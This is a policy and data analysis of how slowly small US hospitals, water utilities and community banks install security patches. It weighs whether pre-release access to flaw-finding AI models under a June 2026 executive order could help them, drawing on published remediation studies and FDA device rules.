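# Slow patching in small hospitals, water utilities and community banks, and the timing of AI model releases

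## Flaws, patches and pre-release windows

A patch changes a piece of software to remove a flaw. It protects a computer only after someone installs it, and small hospitals, water utilities and community banks in the United States often install patches months after they come out. Until they do, an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it to get into their systems.

Slow patching was a problem long before AI. But in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find flaws in many operating systems and work out how to attack them. That month, ICBA (2026), a trade association of community banks, told its members that Anthropic was letting a group of large companies use the model first to secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI had announced its own pilot scheme.

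A pre-release window is the period when selected defenders or a government can use a new AI model but the public cannot. Early defensive access means using the model, or what it has found, to protect systems during that period. The aim is for defenders to remove flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. This is easier to picture for a large software company with its own security engineers than for a town water department.

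### From a flaw to an installed patch

Five things have to happen before a newly found flaw stops being a danger to a hospital, and different people do them:

1. Someone finds the flaw. This may be an independent researcher, an engineer at the company that wrote the product, a criminal or an intelligence service. Any of them may now have an AI model doing much of the searching.
2. The finder reports it, normally in private, to the software maker: the company or project that writes the product and publishes its patches. Criminals and spies skip this step.
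3. The software maker confirms the flaw, writes a change to the code that removes it, and tests that the change breaks nothing else.
4. The software maker publishes the patch, usually with a notice describing the flaw and listing the versions that contain it.
5. Each operator, meaning the hospital, utility or bank that runs the product, installs the patch. To do so it must learn that the patch exists, know that it owns the product, and often find an hour when the system can be off.

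Finding a flaw, reporting it, fixing it and publishing the patch each happen roughly once, but the patch has to be installed separately at every operator, sometimes at thousands of them. The time from publication to installation is called patch latency, and it varies greatly between operators with the same product.

Some software makers run the product for their customers, as with many online services, and can install a patch for all of them at once. If the maker has stopped supporting a product, however, there may be no patch. Community Banking Connections' *Navigating Legacy Technology in Community Banking* (2026), an article in a Federal Reserve periodical, gives the example of Windows 10, which community banks have used widely for a decade. Microsoft ended standard support for it on October 14, 2025. A bank can often buy extended support for a limited period, but any new flaw found after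 that stays unpatched for good.

The remaining option is then a compensating control, a measure that blocks use of a flaw without removing it. The Federal Reserve article recommends several for old bank systems, including separating the systems from the rest of the network and letting them run only approved programs.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch for it exists, so called because the software maker has had zero days to fix it. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that has a patch but is still open on any system where the patch hasn't been installed. The "n" stands for the number of days since the flaw was published. The same flaw can be a zero-day in March and an n-day from April on, and by May one bank may have patched it while another has not.

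Publishing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work back from the lines that changed. Operators who install the patch quickly benefit straight away, but those who install it slowly may be at greater risk until they do, because more people now know where to look for the flaw.

Only a small share of published flaws are ever used in known attacks, and operators with little time need a way to tell which. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog for this purpose. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack and there is a clear remedy to recommend. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws by a deadline, but it has no such authority over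 private banks or county hospitals. For them, the catalog is advice about what to patch first, and it comes only after at least one attack or attempted attack.

### Three kinds of operator

The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 5,121 community hospitals in fiscal year 2024, a category that excludes federal and psychiatric hospitals. Of these, 1,805 are rural and 1,554 are independent, meaning they don't belong to a larger hospital system. The two groups overlap, and neither is an exact count of small hospitals, but they give the order of magnitude. Independence probably matters as much as location for patching, since a large system's head office may maintain the computers at its rural hospitals.

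Many rural hospitals are "critical access hospitals", a Medicare status that limits them to 25 inpatient beds. These hospitals tend to have a few IT generalists who look after everything from patient records to printers, and often have nobody who works on security full time.

Water utilities are far more numerous. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Information about Public Water Systems* defines a community water system as one that supplies the same population all year round. There are about 50,000 of them. NAWC (2026), the association of private water companies, gives 52,000, compared with 3,300 electric utilities, and says more than half serve only a few hundred customers each. NAWC promotes the consolidation of small systems by its members, so it has a reason to stress how scattered the industry is, but its total is close to the usual one. About 91% of drinking water systems serve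 fewer than 10,000 people, according to a notice from the groundwater association NGWA, *EPA announces $30 million to help small and rural communities* (2026).

A much larger figure, over 148,000, also circulates. It covers all public water systems, and so takes in campgrounds, gas stations, and schools and factories with their own supply. (Some hospitals have their own supply too, which makes them water operators as well.)

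In a small rural utility, one certified person may test the water, run the treatment and sign the compliance reports, and also maintain any computers the utility has. Some of these computers are operational technology (OT), which controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. A failed patch on an OT computer can interrupt the water supply.

Banks are the best documented of the three sectors. ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026) reported 3,818 community banks among 4,238 federally insured institutions at the end of June 2026, or nine in ten. They earned $8.7 billion of the industry's $90.1 billion in profit that quarter. The total is shrinking, mostly through mergers, and fell by 41 that quarter.

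The label "community bank" depends on a bank's business and territory as well as its assets, so some community banks are fairly big. The FDIC, which insures deposits, also groups all insured banks by size. At the end of 2024, 646 had assets under $100 million and 2,825 had between $100 million and $1 billion. Together they made up 77% of insured banks and held under 5% of the industry's assets.

Dempsey (2026) described one such bank in written testimony to the House of Representatives. The Bank of Lincoln County, in Tennessee, has $225 million in assets, three branches and 44 employees. A bank like that earns a little under $3 million a year at the average 2025 return for its size class, 1.23% of assets, and would have to pay a security specialist's salary out of that.

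Such specialists are also hard to hire. Larger banks can outbid smaller ones for them, according to *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks*, another article in the Federal Reserve's periodical Community Banking Connections. Many community banks therefore buy a managed service, which is ongoing security or IT work done by an outside firm. Even then, a big upgrade may cost extra, according to the periodical's article on old technology. Most community banks also depend on a core provider, a company that runs the central account-processing software for many banks.

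### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The US government's policy on pre-release windows is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order has a part about access to new models and a part about defending computer systems, and it names small operators only in the latter.

To set a threshold for access to models, the order first requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at attacking and defending computers. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models" (frontier models are those among the most capable of their time). Because the process is classified, a hospital or bank cannot check in advance whether a given model will be covered.

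The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the provision the same way in its summary, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. News reports tended to be less clear. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), for example, described a 30-day review "before release" without specifying release to whom. The difference matters because a software maker or a small bank would get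 the model as a partner, and the order sets no length for the partners' period. Under the order, a developer could use the full 30 days with the government and then give partners either a week or two months, so the public would get the model after 37 days or about 90.

The draft order that Trump declined to sign in May provided for government access to models up to 90 days before wider release, according to a copy obtained by Gizmodo (*Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). Michigan Public reported that Trump said at the time he worried about American companies losing their lead to China. The final order cut the period to 30 days, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted a description of the cut as the latest victory for an industry that wanted less federal oversight. The number of days seems to have been the main change, since Pompilio (2026),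 in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22.

The order's section on models also cannot be read to authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Under that wording, a developer may skip the window and release its model to everyone on the same day, though the wording does not show how agencies have since carried out the order.

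The part about defence has two provisions that bear directly on patching. The first requires the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the National Security Agency, CISA and others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not get in each other's way, check that reported flaws are real, set priorities for fixing them, and coordinate the distribution of patches. Of the five steps above, this covers nearly everything before installation, which is left to the operator.

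Under the other provision, CISA must issue directives and guidance within 30 days that, among other things, make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure to get cybersecurity tools and services, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The provision names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these organizations.

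The phrase "where appropriate" leaves a great deal to the agencies. An agency could comply by helping a rural hospital get an ordinary scanning service and never offer it a frontier model. Accounts of the order tend to omit the phrase. The American Hospital Association's (2026) summary for its members lists frontier models among the tools without the qualification, and American Banker's headline, *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, overstates what the order does. The order also creates no right that a hospital could enforce in court, and everything in it depends on Congress having provided the money.

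The budget office must look for existing grant funds that could go to applicants developing AI tools for detecting flaws. There is no similar provision for the labour of installing patches, and the only staffing measure expands hiring into a federal technology program. If detection increases but installation does not, a small operator could end up with a longer list of known, unpatched flaws than before, though a patch would be available for each one.

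### Two routes to a small operator

A window might help a small operator in two quite different ways.

In the maker route, the software maker gets early access to the model, uses it to find flaws in its own code that its engineers had missed, and publishes patches before the public can use the same model. The operator need not know that AI was involved. One software maker's work can reach every customer, including those with no IT staff, and a pre-release window for software makers involves far fewer parties than one for tens of thousands of utilities. Operators get some of the benefit without installing a patch, either because the software maker runs the product itself or because it removes a flaw from a new version before selling it.

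For everything else, going through the maker produces a patch that somebody still has to install. A model that finds flaws faster may leave operators with many more patches to install in the same working hours. Going through the maker also doesn't help with products like Windows 10 once their support has ended.

The route also depends on vendors giving prompt notice of flaws. Dortch (2026) explains in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* that community banks, unlike large ones, have no software teams of their own and rely more heavily on vendors. If a vendor is slow to tell a bank about a flaw, the bank may not have enough time to protect its network. Dortch therefore advises banks to ask their core provider and their online banking provider how they are responding to the new models. ICBA, which published the guide, had already approached members of Project Glasswing in April on behalf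 of community banks.

In the operator route, the model or its findings go to the operator or to someone acting for it, such as a managed service firm, a core provider or a government body like the clearinghouse. The model is less useful here for finding new flaws than for the later steps. A small bank that discovers a flaw in a product it has bought cannot rewrite the product. It can only report the flaw to the software maker and wait, which returns the process to step two. In the later steps, a model, or a person with its findings, could check which known flaws are present on a particular network and which of those an attacker could reach from the internet. It could also help test a patch before installation. If no patch exists yet, advance warning of a flaw would let the operator temporarily disconnect the affected device.

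There is some evidence that the operator route can speed up patching, though it comes from major banks rather than community banks. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* cites unnamed sources at or close to major banks. One said Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of low- to moderate-severity flaws, and that banks were in some cases patching in days what might previously have waited weeks. The added work could also mean taking systems offline more often.

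These accounts are anonymous and not backed by measurements, and the banks they describe employ their own developers and security teams. The accounts suggest that a list of findings can shorten the last step where there are people to act on it. At a bank with 44 employees in total, the same list might go unaddressed unless an outside firm works through it.

A window protects an operator completely only if all five steps fit inside it. Suppose a software maker gets a model 30 days before the public, finds a flaw on day 5 and publishes a patch on day 20, which would be fast. Operators then have ten days to install it before the public release. A water utility whose contractor visits once a month, on a date unrelated to the patch or the release, has about a one-in-three chance of getting the patch in time, assuming the contractor installs every outstanding patch at each visit.

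An operator can benefit without being completely protected, however, because attackers also need time and do not reach every target on the day a model goes public. If a window brings the publication of a patch forward by a month, and a slow operator then installs it a month earlier than it otherwise would have, the operator is safer for that month even though it installed the patch after the window closed. How much safer depends on how slowly operators patch, how fast attackers move, and whether earlier publication leads to earlier installation or just to a longer wait. The same facts determine whether either route can do much for a small hospital, water utility or community bank when the window lasts only weeks.

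## How patching delay is measured

Most figures on how slowly organizations patch come from security companies. These companies scan computers for known flaws, then scan again days or weeks later to check which flaws are gone. Some run their software inside a customer's network, with the customer's permission, to scan laptops and servers. Others scan from the outside by connecting to internet addresses. Outside scans don't require permission and can cover a million organizations, but they only cover equipment that can be reached from the internet.

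The industry calls getting rid of a flaw remediation, which includes patching, upgrading or removing the program. A scanning company usually summarizes its results in one number, and its choice of measure can make the same operator look quick or slow.

### Averages and half-lives

The most common measure is the mean time to remediate (MTTR), the average time between detecting a flaw and fixing it. Unfixed flaws have no end date, so they aren't counted in the average.

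Suppose a scanner finds ten flaws at a water utility on the same day. The utility fixes four of them, on days 2, 4, 6 and 8. Three months later the other six are still open, but its mean time to remediate is 5 days, which would look excellent in a report to its board, because the mean includes only the flaws it fixed.

A survival curve includes the open flaws by plotting the share of the original set that is still open on each day. Medical researchers use the same method to follow patients after a diagnosis. The utility's curve starts at 100%, falls to 60% by day 8 and then stays flat. The remediation half-life is the day on which the curve reaches 50%, so after three months the utility's half-life is known only to be longer than three months. If the utility then fixes a fifth flaw on day 120, its half-life is 120 days. Fixing that old flaw also raises its mean from 5 days to 28, so a manager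 who wants to keep the mean low has a reason to leave old flaws open.

A scanner often loses sight of a flaw before anyone fixes it, because the study ends or the machine goes offline. Statisticians call such a flaw censored: they know only that it stayed open at least until the last scan. The standard way to draw a survival curve, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, makes use of this partial information. On each day that someone fixes a flaw, it multiplies the share still open by

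1 − (flaws fixed that day ÷ flaws open and in view just before)

Suppose two of the utility's six open flaws are on a computer that drops off the network on day 30. Only four can still be observed when the utility fixes one on day 120, so the estimate falls from 60% to 60% × (1 − 1/4) = 45%. The method assumes that the missing flaws would have been fixed at the same rate as the others, which may be wrong if the utility unplugged that computer because it was too old to patch.

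In real data, too, the mean can fall while part of the curve rises. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by Qualys, which sells scanning and patching software, covers more than 10,000 of the company's customers. The mean time these customers took to close a flaw from the KEV catalog fell by about a quarter, from 32.0 days in the year to October 2024 to 23.6 days in the year to October 2025. Over the same period, the share of such flaws still open 28 days after CISA listed them rose from 27% to 35%. The mean may have fallen partly because flaws that will take more than a year to close can't yet appear in the latest average.

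The area under the curve is also useful because it adds up the days on which an attacker could have used each flaw. By day 120, the four flaws that the water utility fixed quickly have added 20 flaw-days of exposure, and the other six have added 720. Qualys calculated the exposure from Follina, a Windows flaw from 2022. After the flaw became public, the average affected organization had about 20,800 machine-days of exposure, 70% of them after day 23. The machines that an organization patches last therefore account for most of its exposure.

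Measured delay also depends on when counting starts. Patch latency runs from the publication of a patch, but scanning companies mostly count from the day their scanner first detected the flaw or the day CISA added it to the KEV catalog, both of which can come much later. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, studied flaws that Bitsight, a security ratings company, can detect. Flaws with a three-week CISA deadline had typically been public for ten months when CISA listed them. If a bank patches such a flaw two weeks after the listing, its delay is two weeks counted from the listing, but more than ten months counted from the patch's publication if the patch came out when the flaw was made public.

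### The same average on different calendars

Even a mean that covered every flaw would hide how patches arrive. Many operators install them on set dates, such as a monthly maintenance night or the contractor's next visit. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, gives a formula for the average wait when patches come out at random times:

average wait = T/2 + T × (1 − α)/α

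Here T is the number of days between maintenance dates, and α is the share of outstanding patches that the operator installs on each date. The first term is the average wait until the next date. The second is the extra wait for patches that the operator doesn't get to the first time. Quite different routines can produce the same 30-day average:

| Days between maintenance dates | Share of outstanding patches installed each time | Average wait | Installed within 10 days | Installed within 60 days |
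|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 30 days | 17% | 100% |
| 30 | 67% | 30 days | 22% | 89% |
| 15 | 40% | 30 days | 27% | 87% |

If a software maker publishes a patch ten days before the public gets a new AI model, an operator with the 15-day routine will have installed it by the release more often than one with the 60-day routine. If the gap is longer than 60 days, the operator with the 60-day routine will have the patch more often, because it works in big batches and has by then installed everything.

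Omelchenko models attackers who change their methods in response to defences, and calculates the greatest pressure an organization can withstand before attackers adapt faster than its patches arrive. Compared with a smooth flow of patches with the same mean delay of 30 days, releasing patches in batches every two months lowers this maximum by 17.4%, monthly batches lower it by 5.2%, and batches every two weeks lower it by 1.3%.

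These percentages come from invented examples and depend on how fast the attackers adapt, although the two-month figure stayed at about 12% or higher when Omelchenko varied that speed sixteenfold. The table uses only dates, without a model of attackers, and is enough to show that a 30-day mean can't tell us how many patches an operator will have installed when a short pre-release window closes.

### What the large datasets found

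The broadest study is SecurityScorecard's *The Fast and the Frivolous*, which the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, produced from the ratings company's scans. SecurityScorecard scanned 1.6 million organizations over the internet between early 2019 and early 2022, and the analysis covered 2,429 common flaws that such scans can detect. Organizations took 153 days to fix a quarter of their flaws, 361 days to fix half and 537 days to fix three quarters. One organization in ten fixed half its flaws in under three months, while 13% needed 18 to 21 months.

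In those scans, organizations fixed critical flaws hardly any faster than minor ones, and they were no faster when code for attacking a flaw was freely available. The KEV catalog was then only a few months old, and Edwards's later data suggest it has since sped up patching somewhat. Bitsight scans over a million organizations from outside and can detect about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog. Edwards found a half-life of 174 days for KEV flaws and 621 days for others. KEV flaws are more severe on average, which explains some of the gap, but organizations also fixed critical KEV flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws. Even so, they fixed only 40% of KEV flaws by the deadline CISA sets for federal agencies.

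Companies that scan from the inside report much faster patching. An early report, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that nearly 300 organizations using Kenna Security's software took a median of 100 days to fix a flaw, and a quarter of flaws were still open after a year. Among Qualys's customers in the year to October 2025, 68% of KEV flaws were open a week after CISA listed them and 35% after four weeks, so the half-life was between one and four weeks. About 9% were still open after a year, barely fewer than twelve weeks earlier.

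For flaws from the same catalog, Qualys reports a half-life of under a month and Bitsight reports one of nearly six months. One likely reason is that Qualys customers have paid for a list of their flaws and presumably read it, while many of the organizations that SecurityScorecard and Bitsight scan don't know that the scans have found flaws. Scans from inside a network also cover ordinary office computers, which often update themselves. In a set of 52 well-known flaws that Qualys examined, the median time to fix those on office computers was consistently under 14 days, compared with 232 days for one flaw in Cisco network equipment.

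The most widely quoted figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents. They show that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reported that the patching data cover more than 13,000 organizations. A "full" fix probably means an organization has fixed the flaw on every affected machine. That would explain why Qualys, which counts each machine separately, puts the share closed at 91%.

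Verizon's median of 43 days can't be a half-life if it covers the same flaws as the 26% figure. Organizations that have fixed only 26% of a set of flaws have not yet reached the day on which half are fixed. The median must therefore leave out flaws that are still open, as an MTTR does. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* repeats the 32 and 43 days as means, not medians.

Verizon's and Qualys's results are also not independent, because Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records. Tenable, a competitor of Qualys, gave Verizon patching data too, according to its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

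| Study | Organizations | Period | Flaws | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Nearly 300 customers, scanned from inside | Before 2022 | All types | Median 100 days |
| SecurityScorecard | 1.6 million, scanned from outside | 2019 to 2022 | 2,429 internet-facing flaws | Half-life 361 days |
| Edwards | Over 1 million, scanned from outside | Published 2024 | KEV flaws and others | Half-life 174 days (KEV), 621 days (others) |
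| Qualys | Over 10,000 customers, scanned from inside | Year to October 2025 | KEV flaws | 35% open after 28 days |
| Verizon | Over 13,000, several contributors | 2025 | KEV flaws | 26% fully fixed, median 43 days |

The first three rows predate the AI models that find flaws in bulk, and the last two mostly do as well.

### How much an organization can fix in a month

In SecurityScorecard's data, a typical organization fixes about 10% of its open flaws each month, whether it has a hundred or a million. For the middle half of organizations, the rate is between roughly 8% and 12.5%. The earlier study of Kenna customers used a different kind of scan and also found a rate of about 10%, so the figure seems fairly reliable.

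Clearing a tenth of the backlog each month also fits with a half-life of about a year. At that rate, a flaw remains open for ten months on average if the backlog stays the same size. However, the backlog was growing at 41% of organizations.

How more AI-found flaws would affect an operator depends on what causes this limit. An operator that always clears a tenth of its backlog will fix twice as many flaws when twice as many arrive, and no flaw will wait longer than before. But if its staff can only make a certain number of fixes a month, the backlog and the wait will both grow. SecurityScorecard's figure comes from comparing different organizations, so it can't show what happens when one organization's backlog doubles.

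Qualys's figures come closer. Between the last two years of its data, the number of KEV flaws on its customers' machines rose by 78%, and the number its customers closed rose by 68%. So fixes nearly kept up, perhaps because one update often removes many flaws at once. (For a small operator, the number of updates may be a better measure of the work than the number of flaws.)

Verizon suggested that the same data might show a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching by hand. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, is more pessimistic, concluding that no extra investment in staff or tools will close the gap and that organizations need to automate. Abbasi leads threat research at Qualys, which sells such automation.

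There is some support for a limit in the first week after detection, since between 58% and 63% of KEV flaws were still open on day 7 in each of the four years. But the share still open after 28 days fell from 35% to 27% between the second year and the third, even though the number of flaws more than doubled. Obligation also seems to matter. In Edwards's data, federal agencies, which have to meet CISA's deadlines, fixed 63% more KEV flaws on time than other organizations.

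### Why sector rankings disagree

These datasets rank sectors in contradictory ways, so a figure for "healthcare" or "utilities" can't simply be taken from one of them. In SecurityScorecard's data, utilities had a half-life of 270 days, among the fastest of 20 sectors, while finance was third slowest at 426 days. Healthcare took about 15 months. In Cyentia Institute's earlier study, healthcare took five times as long as the leading industries, yet Edgescan, a security testing company, ranked it fastest in 2022. Insurers were much slower than banks in SecurityScorecard's data, but Edwards places them among the faster sectors.

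Much of this probably comes from differences in what each scanner covers. Kenna's customers took 15 times as long to fix half the flaws in products from Oracle, HP and IBM as in Microsoft's. A company that scans a hospital's Windows computers may therefore find that it patches quickly, while one that scans its public web server finds that it patches slowly, though neither has measured the whole hospital.

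Outsourcing shifts flaws from one sector's count to another's. Hotels did surprisingly well in SecurityScorecard's data on how many organizations had open flaws. The study suggests this is because outside firms run their booking and billing systems, so the flaws count against the information sector. The same could easily happen to a community bank whose core provider hosts its online banking.

A scanner may also start looking for a flaw years after the patch came out, when only neglected machines still have it. Bitsight didn't begin detecting a 2020 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server until September 2023. Edwards found that nobody in the data had fixed it by CISA's deadline, and explains that everyone who had patched promptly was missing from the count. This makes a sector with a lot of old software look especially slow.

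The sectors are broad. "Utilities" includes nuclear plants and wind farms, whose patching half-lives differ by about a year, as well as sewage plants, which are among the slow ones. "Finance" includes both banks and insurers. In SecurityScorecard's data, patching speed varies more within sectors than between them, so a sector's average is a poor guide to a small operator in it.

### Small operators in the data

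Size has a more consistent effect. In SecurityScorecard's data, the half-life was 364 days for organizations with up to 10 employees, 334 for those with 11 to 100, 266 for those with 101 to 1,000, and 214 for larger ones. The Tennessee bank with 44 employees would be in the second group. Edwards also found that larger organizations fixed KEV flaws faster, although they were more likely to have one. Still, many small organizations in SecurityScorecard's data are faster than many large ones.

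Flaws had a half-life of about a month at organizations with ten or fewer open, compared with a year at those with hundreds. Having less to patch may therefore help small operators patch faster, but the comparison is partly circular, because an organization that fixes its flaws quickly will have few open at any time.

Small and medium-sized businesses make up most of SecurityScorecard's sample, which is an advantage over the studies of paying customers. But only 38% of the organizations are North American, and all of them had at least one detectable flaw during the three years. Outside scans also miss equipment behind a firewall, which probably includes most pump controllers and medical devices. The headline half-life of 361 days mainly describes organizations with more than 1,000 open flaws each, because they have 98.9% of the flaws. For small operators, the figures by number of employees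 are more useful.

Inside scans cover more of each network than outside scans do, but only at organizations that chose to buy a scanner. Edwards criticizes such studies for this. Bitsight, which sells ratings based on outside scans, has an interest in making that criticism, but it still seems right for small hospitals and utilities. Most of the Fortune 100 are Qualys customers, and the average customer with the Follina flaw had it on about 400 machines. A bank with 44 employees is unlikely to own that many. Verizon reports separately on small and medium-sized businesses, but its table covers how attackers got in and what they took, not patching times.

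That leaves SecurityScorecard's 334 to 364 days as the closest thing to a half-life for small operators. It is more than four years old and covers only internet-facing equipment, but it is still a better rough starting point than the 43-day median or Qualys's 9-day median for closed flaws, because both medians leave out unfixed flaws.

Newer data on American operators comes from a free CISA service that scans critical infrastructure organizations from outside and sends them the results. CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 organizations enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024, and named healthcare and water among the four sectors where adopting its recommended security practices had the most effect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges*, the time to fix KEV flaws fell by 50% for critical ones and 25% for high-severity ones. Problems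 with SSL, which encrypts web traffic, took about 200 days to resolve in 2022 and under 50 by the end of the period. The number of exploitable services per organization fell from 12 to about eight.

These encouraging results suggest that telling organizations about security flaws in their systems speeds up repairs, and the service is free for operators. But the 7,791 organizations come from every critical infrastructure sector and are a small fraction of the total, since there are about 50,000 community water systems alone. They also volunteered, so they probably care more about security than those that didn't.

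Enrolment also roughly tripled over the period. An organization that joined six months before the end could not have closed a case that took 200 days, because CISA had not been scanning it for that long. New members would therefore lower the average time for closed cases even if nobody patched any faster.

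## Small and rural hospitals

Sector rankings conflict partly because each scanner covers different machines, and a hospital has an unusually wide range of them. Its own staff can patch an office computer the same day, but they may have to wait months for the manufacturer before they can patch an infusion pump, which delivers drugs through a drip.

A hypothetical critical access hospital has 25 beds and two IT staff. Someone finds a flaw in an open-source component that many products use to encrypt their connections, and the component's maintainers publish a fix. The hospital can't install the fix directly in most of its equipment. It has to wait for each product's maker to release a patch that includes the fixed component, so one flaw leads to several patches that arrive on different dates.

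### Office computers

Browsers and many other programs on office computers update themselves. The IT staff can install the remaining patches without asking anyone, usually overnight because many updates require a restart. This disrupts care only slightly. Wards use computers around the clock, so a nurse may have to walk to another one for a few minutes.

*Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative*, a 2023 review by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), drew on 20 interviews and two surveys, one of 377 hospitals or hospital groups and one of 59. According to HHS, software makers typically release patches for most critical flaws within 14 days, except for flaws in medical devices. In the smaller survey, 87% of medium and large hospitals said they patched operating systems during regular maintenance, and all of them said they patched other programs as soon as possible.

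Hospitals volunteered for both surveys and reported on themselves, so the true figures are probably lower. But Qualys's median of under 14 days for office computers suggests that the hospitals' claims are roughly right for those machines, although the median isn't specific to hospitals.

### The records system

Many hospitals use an electronic health record system that runs on its vendor's computers and is accessed over the internet. The vendor installs patches for its customers, possibly within days. The hospital doesn't have to do anything, but it also has little power to make the vendor patch faster. In the smaller HHS survey, hospitals reported only 43% coverage of routine checks on whether suppliers meet their contracts, so many may not know how quickly their vendor patches.

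Other hospitals run the records system on their own server. Their IT staff may have to wait for the system's maker to confirm that it works with the patch, and then find a night to take it offline. While the system is offline, doctors and nurses work on paper, without easy access to past test results or allergy lists.

Some hospitals told HHS that cloud services were becoming unaffordable and that they used the cloud only for less important programs. So the hospitals with the least money for IT staff may be the ones that have to patch their own records servers.

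### Network equipment

IT staff can patch firewalls and switches themselves, but restarting one cuts off everyone who connects through it. If another company hosts the records system, doctors lose access to records until the connection returns. A large hospital can often switch to a spare firewall during the update, but a small hospital may have only one, and nobody on site who would know what to do if it failed to restart.

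Patching may take an hour, so most of the delay is waiting for a scheduled date and a qualified person. Qualys found a median delay of 232 days for one flaw in Cisco network equipment, even among organizations that pay for scanning.

HHS found that 89% of surveyed hospitals scanned for flaws at least quarterly, but only 53% had a documented plan for dealing with what they found. In interviews, hospitals said they could get scan results fairly easily but had difficulty deciding what to fix first and finding the staff to do it.

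A hospital that sets aside an hour a month for network maintenance loses 12 hours a year, at times it chooses. It loses 720 hours in a month-long outage after an attack. In hours alone, the maintenance is worthwhile if it prevents one such outage in 60 years.

### Medical devices

An infusion pump or a scanner may run ordinary Windows or contain the same flawed component as an office computer. But the hospital generally can't patch the device alone, because the manufacturer has to check that it still works safely with the patch. Then the hospital's technicians install the patch or the manufacturer sends an engineer.

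Staff have to take a device out of use while it is being patched. They can do this with infusion pumps a few at a time, if they can find them all. A hospital with one CT scanner may have to send stroke patients elsewhere until the engineer has finished.

About 60% of hospitals in the smaller HHS survey said they routinely patched medical devices when the manufacturer released a patch. Many older devices no longer get patches. The think tank FDD (2026) told Medicare's administrators that security updates have ended for the operating systems in many connected devices, including infusion pumps, scanners and wearable monitors. In the HHS review, 96% of hospitals said they were using unsupported operating systems or software with known flaws. A hospital with one such machine would count towards the 96%, so the figure doesn't show how common these machines are within a hospital.

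Even scanning for flaws has disrupted older devices and affected patient care, according to HHS, so a small hospital may reasonably leave those devices out of its scans. It can still put them on a separate part of the network, a compensating control that 52% of hospitals said they used. But if that separation cuts a monitor off from the records system, the monitor can't send its readings there.

HHS also found in 2023 that attackers rarely used medical devices to disrupt hospitals, which makes slow device patching less alarming. But AI models that find flaws easily could make obscure devices more attractive to attackers than they were then.

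### What device makers must do

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a "cyber device" has to meet security requirements when it applies for permission to sell it. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that a cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that an attacker could exploit. The maker must provide:

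- a plan for finding and dealing with flaws in a reasonable time after the device is on the market;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, along with updates and patches after sale;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

The list of components would help in the imaginary case above by showing which devices contain the flawed part. The statute requires the maker to give the list to the health secretary, but does not itself entitle a hospital to a copy.

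Under Section 524B, the maker must patch known unacceptable flaws "on a reasonably justified regular cycle" and critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible out of cycle", according to the statutory text reproduced by the security firm Blue Goat Cyber. The section sets no deadline in days. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces these categories of risk to the FDA's 2016 guidance. Under that guidance, a risk is uncontrolled if the remaining danger of harm to patients is unacceptable. A flaw that could expose patients' records but not injure anyone can normally wait for the regular cycle.

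Section 524B's requirements don't cover applications that makers submitted before March 29, 2023, so a hospital could buy a new machine today whose design is exempt. An older design becomes subject to the requirements only if its maker changes it in a way that requires a new FDA review. The maker must then provide a plan and a list of components. The FDA's February 2026 guidance, which Innolitics reprints, also recommends that the maker disclose whether any critical flaws with uncontrolled risk remain. But routine security patches don't usually need FDA review, so patching an old device won't normally bring it under the law.

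The main standard for these older devices is the FDA's 2016 guidance, which is not binding. Under it, a maker that learns of a flaw posing an uncontrolled risk should tell customers and suggest interim protections within 30 days, and distribute a fix within 60 days.

Makers have some incentive to meet these deadlines. They must normally report such flaws to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce this requirement if the maker meets both deadlines, belongs to a group that shares information about flaws, and knows of no deaths or serious injuries. A maker that misses the 60-day deadline must file the report. If it never deals with the flaw, the FDA may treat the device as violating the law.

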